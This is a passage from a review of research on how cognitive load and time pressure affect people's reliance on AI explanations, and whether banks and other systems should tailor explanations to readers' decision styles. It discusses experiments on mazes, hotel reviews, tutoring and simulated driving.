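In this example, the explanation reduces overreliance only on the busy day. Under the cost-benefit account, load can therefore make explanations more useful as well as less useful. An experiment that compares people with and without a deadline could find that the deadline increases the benefit of an explanation, removes it or makes no difference, depending on how tight the deadline is and how hard the task already was.

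### Finding the way out of a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments where people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by following the path.

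The first experiment, with 340 people, varied maze size. When people saw only suggestions, they copied more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. The table shows how much the drawn path reduced overreliance, apparently in log-odds.

| Maze | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10 squares) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
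| Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

In hard mazes, showing the path as an explanation cut the odds of copying a wrong answer by about 82% and made people more accurate. This is good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without forcing people to think.

The maze study is weaker evidence that explanations help more when the task is harder. The researchers tested the effect separately for each maze size and found it only in the hard mazes, which doesn't show that the effect differs between sizes. Based on the published intervals, the effect in hard mazes was only about 1.4 standard errors larger than in easy ones and about 1.1 larger than in medium ones.

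The other experiments changed the remaining parts of the inequality. When the AI gave its path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which are harder to check than a line, people copied more wrong answers than with the line and did no better than with the suggestion alone. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it copied a wrong answer. That is only about 45 decisions, so the true rate could be as high as 7%. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance among 114 people.

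People put a small monetary value on saving effort. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and solving it with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment after each choice to find the amount at which each person had no preference between the two options. People gave up about 19 credits (just under 2 cents) more for a drawn path than for written directions. They also gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones.

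A path in a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone who follows it will know whether the AI is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that feature-importance explanations, like Dana's, give only a rough understanding of a model and don't necessarily show whether its prediction is true. For these explanations, d in the inequality is small, so Lee may be right to ignore Dana's even on a quiet day.

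The load in these experiments also came from the maze itself. Drawing the path through a large maze removes most of its difficulty, but an explanation can't remove a deadline or stop a phone from ringing. These experiments therefore don't show whether explanations help people whose load comes from outside the task.

### Reasons as a sign of competence

The idea that people respond to the mere presence of a reason goes back to an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which a researcher asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let them go first. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for a small request of five pages. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the researcher said they were in a rush, 94% did. But 93% also agreed when the researcher said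 "because I have to make copies", which gives no reason for going first, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies.

The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s, offers an explanation. In *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues summarise it as holding that people process a message either by a central route, examining it in detail, or by a peripheral route, relying on superficial cues. People take the central route only if they are both motivated and able to, and a heavy cognitive load makes them less able. A hurried loan officer might therefore notice that the system has given three reasons without checking whether they are good ones.

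Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in an app that recommended meals. They asked 30 people to make a diet plan for their mother, who didn't like salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw real explanations of how the app used the mother's details to calculate her needs and how certain it was. The table shows how many of the ten people in each group gave each response.

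| | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Empty explanations raised trust almost as much as real ones, and more people felt they understood the algorithm after learning nothing about it than after reading a real explanation. But with groups of ten, a gap of four salads to none would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

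One of the empty texts also claimed that the salad was the best choice for losing weight. It gave no reason, but told people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this claim rather than to the presence of an explanation.

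Other studies suggest that people do notice what an explanation contains. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them "bogus" explanations that sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI had made its prediction. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than with none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image-recognition system when its explanations made little sense to them. In the mazes, too, written directions didn't increase overreliance compared with the suggestion alone, even though they were hard to read and so seemed likely to serve as a mere cue to trust the AI.

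These results are evidence against the view that any explanation makes people trust a system more. The narrower claim that hurried people use explanations as cues could still be true, because someone with plenty of time can see that a text is nonsense. Eiband and colleagues didn't hurry anyone either, so their results can't show that load strengthens the effect of explanations on trust.

### Explanations against the clock

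The two accounts lead to different predictions about people who are too busy to check wrong advice. If busy people ignore explanations, they should copy the AI's mistakes equally often with or without an explanation. If they treat explanations as a sign of competence, they should copy more mistakes when an explanation is present. To test which is right, researchers have to hurry people both with and without explanations.

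In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People working alone get this right only about 55% of the time. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group got the advice alone. A second also saw a feature-importance explanation, which highlighted words that had influenced the model. The third got a short argument for the AI's answer, written by ChatGPT. Each person judged eight reviews without a time limit and another eight in which they earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer given within 30 seconds.

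The researchers measured how often people corrected a wrong answer after good advice and how often they kept a right answer after bad advice. Without explanations, time pressure hardly affected corrections, but people gave up right answers more often. With either type of explanation, time pressure lowered both scores. The ChatGPT arguments had improved both scores when there was no time pressure, but time pressure cancelled that benefit (p < .01 for each drop, without correction for multiple tests).

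Haduong and Smith conclude that stressed participants relied more heavily on the AI. That would explain why they gave up right answers, but it should also have led them to correct more of their own mistakes, and they corrected fewer. The drop in both scores suggests that hurried people became worse at telling good advice from bad. This fits the idea that they stopped reading closely better than it fits the cue account, since a sign of competence should have made people accept good advice more often too.

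The evidence is too weak to reject either account. The AI was right on half of the reviews, so under time pressure each person saw only four pieces of good advice and four of bad. People were close to guessing, so about two of each four would have counted towards a score. A significant drop with the ChatGPT arguments also doesn't show that the drop was larger than with no explanation.

It isn't clear that participants lacked time, either, since they took about 20 seconds on average and had 30. Haduong and Smith compare this to "choking", when anxiety makes people perform badly at an important moment. A timer may therefore work partly by making people nervous, which is different from using up their working memory.

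In another set of eight reviews in the same experiment, people lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. In the mazes, a larger bonus did reduce overreliance. This may be because checking was useful in the mazes but not for the reviews. ChatGPT could have written an equally fluent argument for the opposite answer, so studying its reasons more carefully may not have helped people judge whether its answer was right.

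### Falling back on the easiest answer

Most other experiments on time pressure varied the advice but not the explanation. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended a medicine and always explained its choice by naming an intermediate symptom that led to it. The researchers varied only whether people saw the recommendation and explanation immediately or after giving their own answer.

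They analysed data from 316 people in their second experiment. About half of them saw a timer with a recommended limit of one minute per alien. Overreliance here means choosing the AI's medicine when it was wrong or only second best. The accuracy score gives half a point for a second-best medicine.

| | No help | Help first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance, no timer | – | 41% | 36% |
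| Overreliance, timer | – | 59% | 44% |
| Seconds per alien, no timer | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per alien, timer | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Accuracy score, no timer | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy score, timer | 51% | 74% | 76% |

People who saw the AI's help first copied significantly more of its poor recommendations with the timer than without it (p = .008). The increase was smaller for people who answered first, but the two increases differ by only about 1.2 standard errors. The timer also seems to have made the help more valuable. People who saw the help first outscored people without help by 11 points without the timer and by 23 points with it. The difference between those gains is about 1.7 standard errors, so the evidence is only suggestive.

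Load can thus increase both overreliance and the benefit of assistance, because hurried people make so many mistakes on their own. But nobody got a recommendation without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation added anything. Swaroop and colleagues ask whether a recommendation alone would have led to similar results.

Cognitive load is hard to study within the same person because its effects can persist after it ends. In their first experiment, the researchers switched the timer on and off between five-minute blocks and found no significant change in overreliance (p = .13). People who had worked against the timer stayed fast after it disappeared. The participants who judged hotel reviews also worked under every kind of pressure, in random order, so some of the effect of the time limit may have carried over into their other answers.

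People can become less likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they have less time to consider it. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) found this using spatial reasoning and counting tasks. The study separately varied the time people had for their own first answer, and reducing that time had different effects in different tasks. It did not compare types of explanation.

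One way to reconcile this with the alien experiment is that hurry makes people choose the easiest answer, which is the AI's if it is already on the screen, or their own if they have already given one. An explanation would then mostly help them justify the answer they were going to give anyway.

This can't be the full explanation, because the people who judged hotel reviews also answered before seeing any advice, yet time pressure made them abandon right answers more often. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) similarly reports slightly higher reliance on AI advice under time pressure in a pathology task, averaging 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 without pressure. Those are descriptive averages of 280 estimates each, and people's confidence was almost identical in both conditions (3.63 and 3.65 out of 5).

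### Hard decisions and second tasks

Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024) varied both explanations and load in *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*. They had 34 people make decisions of varying difficulty in a laboratory and used EEG to measure their mental workload. People relied on the AI appropriately when a decision caused little workload, but tended to overrely on it when a decision caused a lot. Explanations made no significant difference to reliance in either case.

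The EEG study's result may differ from the result for hard mazes because a drawn path makes a hard maze much easier to check, and the explanations in the EEG study may not have done the same for its hard decisions. The study was also small. With 34 people, even the most efficient design, where everyone decides both with and without explanations, has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about half a standard deviation or larger. Detecting that explanations help more under one level of workload than another would usually require an even larger difference.

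The EEG data show that hard decisions took more mental work, but not that this work caused the overreliance. People usually know less about the answer to a hard question, and it is reasonable to defer to an adviser when you don't know. Lee might accept a recommendation about an unusual business loan because of inexperience with such loans, even with plenty of time and no distractions.

Researchers could separate the effects of mental load from those of ignorance by asking a random half of participants to remember a seven-digit number while they read about each applicant. Everyone would face the same decisions and explanations. Participants could also take as much time as they want, so they should rush less than they would with a timer. Psychologists have long used such memory tasks, but there appear to be no experiments that combine one with different explanations of an AI's prediction. Haduong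 and Smith list multi-tasking among the pressures that future research should study alongside explanations.

### Hurried users of language models

The experiment using ChatGPT's arguments about hotel reviews comes closest to directly testing how cognitive load changes the value of a language model's explanations. Other recent experiments vary whether people have an assistant, or who they think is advising them, rather than the explanations they receive.

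In *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, 71 people played a game in which they decided whether to trust another player. They received advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT or from another participant. Participants followed about 41% to 42% of the advice, whatever its source and whether or not they faced a timer. The sample fell short of the planned minimum of 104, and the timed rounds always came second, so practice could have hidden an effect of time pressure. The advice came without reasons, so the study provides no evidence about explanations.

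The University of Chicago describes a CHI conference experiment on how time limits and access to a language model affect critical thinking. People who had the model from the beginning seemed to deliberate less even when they had enough time, and returned to the source documents less often once they had started writing. So a lack of time isn't the only reason people fail to check. Giving someone like Lee an extra ten minutes may not help much if the assistant's answer is available from the start.

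### Does a small working memory make people want fewer explanations?

Researchers can also compare people who already differ in mental capacity. Liebherr and colleagues expected people with more working memory to want explanations more, because they have more capacity to think about them. In an online study, 215 people saw three to six numbers appear in different boxes of a three-by-three grid, and then had to recall which number had been where. They also read about three AI systems and rated from 0 to 10 how important it was to understand how each one reached its decisions.

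| System | Average importance | Correlation with working memory |
|---|---|---|
| Detects skin cancer | 7.31 | .013 |
| Chooses posts for a social media feed | 6.20 | −.073 |
| Sets the price of car insurance | 7.56 | −.008 |

None of the correlations is significant, but that is informative only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. With 215 people, the 95% interval around each correlation extends about .13 or .14 in either direction. For skin cancer, it runs from about −.12 to .15. At the upper limit, someone with a working memory one standard deviation above average would rate an explanation as 0.15 × 2.91 ≈ 0.4 points more important. These results rule out a strong link, and even a modest positive one is unlikely.

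Measurement error may have made the correlation look slightly weaker than it is. If the memory test had a reliability of .8 and the single question about importance had a reliability of .55, an observed correlation of .15 would correspond to a true one of about .22. Liebherr and colleagues also excluded outliers on the memory test. This is commonly done to remove careless participants, but it could also remove people with an unusually small working memory, for whom long explanations might be hardest. The remaining participants scored 45 out of 60 on average, and two-thirds had qualified for university. If capacity matters only below some minimum, the study could easily have missed its effect in this sample.

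A bigger limitation is that nobody read an explanation. The study measured whether people want one, not which type they prefer, how much they learn from it or whether it improves their decisions. Dana's complete explanation contains more facts than someone with a small working memory can easily hold, but that person may be as interested as anyone else in why the bank refused the loan. If so, they need a shorter explanation or one they can reread, rather than none.

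The kind of decision mattered more than capacity. People rated explanations as significantly more important for skin cancer and insurance than for social media. That fits the cost-benefit account, in which people put in more effort when more is at stake. People's opinion of their own intellect correlated weakly with wanting an explanation of insurance prices (.137), but not with wanting one in the other two scenarios. Since the researchers tested three scenarios, that one correlation could be due to chance.

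Research on other kinds of automation gives another reason to look at behaviour. Liebherr and colleagues cite a study in which people with less working memory trusted an automated system more, perhaps because they had to depend on it. If the same is true of loan advice, an officer with less working memory might ask for the same explanation as a colleague but be more likely to accept the advice without using the explanation.

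### An experiment that would separate the two accounts

Very few studies vary both cognitive load and explanations. The maze and EEG experiments did so by making decisions harder. The hotel-review experiment added a time limit, and it is the only one that compared different types of explanation under pressure from outside the task. The experiments that imposed load put people in Lee's position, as someone who receives advice. Almost no research examines how a worried or distracted applicant such as Dana reads the reasons for a refusal.

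A better test would give people AI advice with no explanation, an empty explanation or a real one, and ask half of each group to remember a number at the same time. The cases where the AI is wrong matter most. If busy people ignore explanations, all three groups should copy the AI's mistakes about equally often under a heavy load. If they use explanations as cues, both empty and real explanations should lead them to copy more mistakes than advice alone. Adding a medium load would test whether real explanations help most when people are busy but not overwhelmed, as in the example of Lee's three days.

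Such an experiment would have to be large because it would test an interaction. In the alien study, people's overreliance rates had a standard deviation of roughly 30 percentage points. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 280 people in each of the six groups, or about 1,700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that load changes the effect of a real explanation by 10 points. Testing everyone both with and without the memory task would reduce that number, but only if the habits people form under load don't carry over to the easier condition, and in the alien study they did carry over.

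## Should explanations be fitted to the person who reads them?

Even if a bank could measure Dana's decision-making style and mental load perfectly, it would still have to decide whether to send the explanation that people like her prefer or the one that best helps them understand the refusal and plan their next step. Several recent experiments suggest that these are often different explanations.

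### Liking one format and doing better with another

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) had 231 online workers watch clips of a simulated self-driving car on a highway and predict what it would do next. Each participant then received an explanation of the car's rules and predicted again. The explanations all described the same rules, either as a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text or a short computer program.

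People with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text, after adjustment for their earlier answers. But people with the simplified text rated their explanation as more useful than people with the tree rated theirs. Nobody saw both, so the ratings don't show which explanation any one person would prefer.

The experiment also tested whether the format should be fitted to a person's learning style or experience with computer science. Whether people called themselves visual or verbal learners made no significant difference. The tree had a smaller advantage over the simplified text among people with little computer science experience, but it probably still helped them. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience. If they alone had produced the average lead of 1.3 questions, each would have needed about six extra right answers,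 and there were only four questions.

Language models can also lay out their reasoning in different formats. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people six formats and asked them to find mistakes planted in some of the solutions. A false alarm means that someone reported a mistake in a correct solution. These were the four most popular formats.

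| Format | Favourite of | False alarms | Mistakes located |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then the steps | 13 people | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain steps | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A series of smaller problems | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the steps | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats but check plain steps better. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. The preference vote was 13 to 11, practically a tie, so people failed to favour the best format but did not clearly favour a worse one. The false-alarm figures for the top two formats fit 5 people out of 26 and 2 out of 26, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in locating mistakes, roughly 12 out of 21 against 21 out of 22, is much harder to dismiss.

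People also had some idea of which format worked. When asked which one made errors easiest to detect, 16 of the 50 chose plain steps, more than chose any other format. A bank might therefore get a better answer by asking customers which explanation would best help them spot a mistake than by asking which they like.

### When the favourite also works best

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that how people felt matched how they performed in some cases but not in others. In their first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either text from a language model or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when the AI's answer appeared and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed when the answer appeared, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of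 5 after the explanation.

A second study tested four kinds of support with 100 people solving similar puzzles. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a language model's explanation answered correctly 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option. Each figure comes from only 80 decisions, and the differences between the four kinds of support weren't significant (p = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models. Overall accuracy was about the same with every kind of support.

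In the third study, which used verbal reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, language-model explanations were clearly the best. People who read them got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 55.5% for those who read explanations by human experts and 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, more than any other group, and gave their explanations the highest ratings for clarity, understanding and trust. One reason may be that a written argument is easier to compare with a written question than with a pattern of shapes.

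So people's ratings are sometimes a good guide, but a bank can't know whether that is true in its own case without testing how well people perform. After that test, it no longer needs the ratings as a substitute.

### Showing reasons to students who skip them

A system can also fit explanations to people by working against their habits. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) studied a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm for solving problems with many constraints, such as timetables. The program tracks how each student works and offers hints, for example to use the reset button less often. The researchers added six optional pages that explained why the student had received a hint and how the program had chosen it.

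An eye tracker showed that students low in need for cognition spent less time looking at the explanations. Access to explanations made students trust the hints more, but they learned about as much without explanations (45% of the possible improvement) as with them (49%). Explanations seemed to help students low in conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and diligent, and to hold back those high in it (p = .035). But the researchers tested 11 characteristics this way, and even if none mattered, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one would look significant.

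Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, built on both findings. They recruited students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness. For one group, the first page of the explanation opened with each hint, and if students closed the explanation within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading. The other group used the original program, where students had to click to see any explanation.

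The new version got students to spend longer on the explanations, an average of 34 seconds per hint compared with 7 seconds in the other group. The opening page probably explains the increase, since seven of the ten students who saw the message dismissed it. Students with the new version also gained 70% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% for the others.

That difference is almost three standard deviations, which is very large for a small change to a teaching program. A larger experiment would probably find a smaller effect, because this one had 34 students and its comparison group did much worse than either group in the earlier study. More importantly, everyone in the study had the same two traits, so the result supports showing explanations immediately to such students but can't establish that other students need something different. A program that opened the first page for everyone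 might do just as well without a personality test.

The study is still useful for distinguishing between explanations that follow a reader's habits and explanations that compensate for them. A system that gave these students only what they were inclined to read would have given them almost nothing. They didn't especially enjoy being given more, and they tended to rate the explanations as more confusing and distracting than the other group did, though the differences were not significant.

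### Learning when to help

Buçinca and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from feedback which action works best in each situation. Their participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For example, a low-impact exercise such as swimming would suit someone with osteoporosis. An AI could help, but it was wrong in about a quarter of cases.

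The method has three parts:

- The *state* describes the situation. It recorded whether the person was high or low in need for cognition, which of four considerations decided the question, whether the AI was right, how well the person had done so far on that consideration, and how well they had done on three opening questions. With four considerations and two values for everything else, there were 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states.
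- The *action* is the help the system gives. It could give nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.
- The *reward* tells the system how well the action worked:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd.

Here p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they later answer a question on the same consideration correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 rewards accuracy now, and setting it to 1 rewards learning.

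The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward follows from action a in state s. After each decision, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The bracket is the difference between the outcome and the system's estimate of it. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ sets how much the next state s′ counts. When the goal was accuracy, the researchers set γ to 0, so each estimate settles near the share of people who answered correctly with that help in that state. The system then chooses the help with the highest estimate in each state, and this set of choices is called a policy.

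The researchers trained the policies on answers from 142 people, who each made 24 decisions with randomly varied help. This gave 3,408 decisions for 256 combinations of state and action, or about 13 for each. An average of 13 right-or-wrong answers has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points, so many of a policy's individual choices could be wrong even if the policy works well overall.

In experiments with 316 and 964 new people, both those high and those low in need for cognition made more accurate decisions with the accuracy policy than when they always received a recommendation and an explanation. In the second experiment, the policy also led to more accurate decisions than explanations alone or randomly chosen help. Two groups did better than the AI by itself. People high in need for cognition scored 75% in the first experiment, where the AI scored 71%, and people low in it scored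 77% in the second, where the AI scored 73%.

But fitting help to the person contributed little to the gain in accuracy. The accuracy policies for the two groups didn't differ significantly (p = .10). Both mostly gave a recommendation when the AI was right and withheld help when it was wrong. They could do this because the state included whether the AI was right, which the researchers knew in advance and a bank would not. A real system would have to rely on an imperfect signal, such as the AI's confidence. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in their visual puzzles would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the system had decided by itself the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people. That rule also depends on the case rather than on who the person is.

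The learning policy depended on people's need for cognition (p = .002). It more often gave people with a low need for cognition an explanation without a recommendation. In the first experiment, these people learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but the second experiment found no significant difference. Neither experiment found that either group learned more with the learning policy than when they always received both a recommendation and an explanation.

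Nobody in these experiments received the policy made for the other group, so the results can't show that matching the policy to need for cognition helped. Giving a random half of each group the other group's policy would test this.

### Balancing approval against mistakes

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) compared fitting explanations to people's preferences with fitting them to their performance. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city while an assistant suggested turns and explained them with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned to recognise the flawed explanations that came with them.

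In a first study with 30 people, sentences were the most popular format. They also led people to accept wrong advice less often than highlighted images did, while trees best prevented several mistakes in a row. People didn't do noticeably better with the format they favoured, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate advantage.

The researchers then built a system that learned from each person's approval and mistakes. It kept one set of probabilities for choosing the formats a person liked (P) and another for choosing the formats that led to good turns (T), and mixed them:

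B = λP + (1 − λ)T.

The system predicted which way the person would turn. λ was high when it predicted a good turn, which gave the most weight to the person's taste, and low when it predicted a wrong turn, which gave the most weight to performance. In an invented example, someone dislikes trees but does well with them, so the chance of a tree is 10% under P and 60% under T. If the predicted chance of a good turn is 90%, λ is 0.9 and the chance of a tree is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%. If the predicted chance of a good turn is only 10%, λ is 0.1 and the chance of a tree rises to 55%.

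Sixty people each tried this balanced system and one alternative. They accepted more wrong advice from a system based only on their approval than from the balanced one (p = .02). They gave the approval-based system better feedback while using it, but afterwards tended to say that the balanced one had suited them better. Perhaps people judge whether a system fits them partly by whether they reach their destination.

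The balanced system didn't differ significantly from one that gave everyone explanations in sentences. If the 60 people were divided equally among the four alternatives, 15 made this comparison, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Tailoring may therefore still have a smaller advantage. But it needed feedback at every junction and advance knowledge of the right turn, whereas the fixed format needed only one earlier study with 30 people.

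### How accurately must a bank sort people?

Tailoring can also do harm if it puts people in the wrong group. In the invented ratings of Dana's explanations, rational readers gave the detailed version 4.2 and the brief one 3.6, while intuitive readers gave them 3.5 and 3.9. If the two groups are the same size, the detailed version is the best single explanation, with an average of 3.85. Giving every reader the version their group rated higher would average (4.2 + 3.9) / 2 = 4.05, so tailoring can add at most 0.2 of a point.

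If the bank sorts a share q of each group correctly, rational readers average 4.2q + 3.6(1 − q) and intuitive readers average 3.9q + 3.5(1 − q). The average for everyone is

3.55 + 0.5q.

| What the bank sends | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Detailed version to everyone | 3.85 |
| Tailored, 50% sorted correctly | 3.80 |
| Tailored, 60% sorted correctly | 3.85 |
| Tailored, 70% sorted correctly | 3.90 |
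| Tailored, everyone sorted correctly | 4.05 |

At 60% accuracy, the bank gains nothing by testing its customers. The break-even point is above 50% because the default explanation is already good. Sorting changes the explanation only for people labelled intuitive. Each one who really is intuitive gains 0.4, but each rational person with the wrong label loses 0.6. Most people describe themselves as rational, which raises the break-even point further. If two-thirds of applicants were rational, the bank would have to sort 75% correctly.

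How well a questionnaire sorts people depends on its correlation r with whatever really determines who benefits from detail. If both are normally distributed and the bank splits people at the median, the share it sorts correctly is

½ + arcsin(r) / π.

Sorting 60% of people correctly, the break-even point, requires a correlation of about .31, and sorting 70% correctly requires about .59. The two rational scales in the Spanish study correlated at only .24. If one scale identified exactly who benefits from detail and the bank used the other, the bank would sort about 58% of people correctly and do slightly worse than with no tailoring.

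The bank would do better to follow a more cautious rule and send everyone the detailed version except applicants who, judging by their scores, are very likely to be intuitive. If p is the probability that a person is intuitive, the brief version is better when 0.4p > 0.6(1 − p), which means when p is above 60%. If its probabilities were accurate, the bank would never expect to do worse than with its default.

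All of this assumes that the two groups want opposite things. If both want the same thing, such as specific reasons for loan decisions, then even sorting readers perfectly has no benefit.

Some differences between readers, such as their roles, can be identified without a questionnaire. Bahel and colleagues describe a study of a simulated system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred less detailed explanations and clinicians preferred more detailed ones. A bank knows that Dana is an applicant and Lee is a loan officer, so it can give them different explanations without any risk of sorting them wrongly.

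### One default, layers of detail or a choice

The cheapest alternative to tailoring explanations is to give everyone the same good default. The driving study suggests that such a default can be hard to improve on, but some people may be unable to use it. In the tutoring study by Conati and colleagues, explanations made the hints less confusing for strong readers but more confusing for weak ones. The researchers ran 99 such tests, so the result needs confirmation, but it is plausible because the explanations contained a lot of text. A bank should therefore test its default on people who read poorly or struggle with numbers, as well as on average customers.

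Another option is to put a short explanation first and let people open more detail. The tutoring program did this with its six pages. Of the 30 students who had access to explanations, 24 opened them at least once, and they visited about three pages each time. About two-thirds of these visits were to the first two pages, which explained why the student had received the hint. Nobody opened the deepest page, on how the program had ranked the hints. The layers let people stop when they had read enough, but also meant that many never saw the later pages.

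The first layer therefore has to contain everything essential. The counterfactual alone wouldn't be enough for Dana, because it omits the debts. "We refused the loan mainly because of two missed payments and your debts" is almost as short and includes them. The second layer could give the exact contributions, and the third could offer a tool for trying out changes.

Layered explanations also suit a reader's changing cognitive load better than explanations chosen by a style score. Lee can read one line while the phone is ringing and open the rest later, without anyone having to measure how busy Lee is.

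Leaving the choice to readers favours people who already like to read. When Buçinca and colleagues put help behind a button, people high in need for cognition pressed it 52% of the time and people low in it only 21%. Not pressing it can protect people from wrong advice, but it isn't always a deliberate choice. In the study by Bahel and colleagues, nine students in the comparison group never opened an explanation. Four of them saw no need for one, two didn't want the distraction, and three hadn't noticed the button.

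Letting people choose a format is riskier than letting them choose how much to read, because they can be satisfied with a format that makes mistakes harder to find. The most promising design shows everyone a tested explanation without requiring a click, and makes further detail optional. No experiment described here has compared this design with a tailored system, so the evidence for it concerns only its separate parts.

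### Profiles, labels and flattery

Tailoring explanations to people's decision-making style requires information about how they think, and a company could use that information against them. For example, a lender could identify customers who rarely read the details and so are least likely to notice a fee. Buçinca and colleagues warn that scores for skill or motivation could lead to discrimination at work. Conati and colleagues suggest that software may be able to infer traits from clicks and eye movements, so people might not know that they have been scored.

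One reply is to let people control the data. Buçinca and colleagues argue that only the person using the system should decide what it tracks, and that users rather than their managers should set its goals. A bank could also replace a hidden personality score with a setting the customer can see, such as "short version first". That would be better, but the setting would still reveal something about the customer. Not collecting the information is safer, and judging by the arithmetic above, a bank would often lose very little by it.

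Tailoring could also treat people unequally. If Dana gets only the counterfactual and a neighbour with the same record gets the full explanation, only the neighbour learns that the debts mattered and can check whether the bank has the right figure. The bank can avoid this by tailoring the order and format of the reasons while giving everyone access to all of them.

A label can also become permanent. Someone labelled intuitive might see only brief explanations, get no practice with longer ones and never have a chance to show that the label was wrong. A system can reduce this risk by continuing to try different formats. Silva and colleagues' system chose formats at random, with probabilities that shifted as people gave feedback or made mistakes. No format disappeared, though people sometimes got an explanation that suited them less. Tailoring can also widen what people read, as it did for the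 students who got the first page automatically.

Tailoring may make people comfortable with weak reasoning, and this objection has the most direct evidence. A system that learns from approval will favour explanations that make people feel informed, whether or not they are. It would, for example, hide detail from people like the "explanation foes" in the consumer studies. In the driving study, the system that adapted to people's approval also led them to accept more wrong advice.

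One remedy is to reward the system for people's performance, but that requires knowing the right answer. A bank finds out only years later whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out about the applicants it refused. People's understanding of the model is easier to check, because the bank can run the model to get the right answers. The bank could ask test readers whether Dana would have got the loan without the debts. It could then compare how many readers answer such questions correctly with each version of the explanation, and choose a better one without keeping a profile of anyone.
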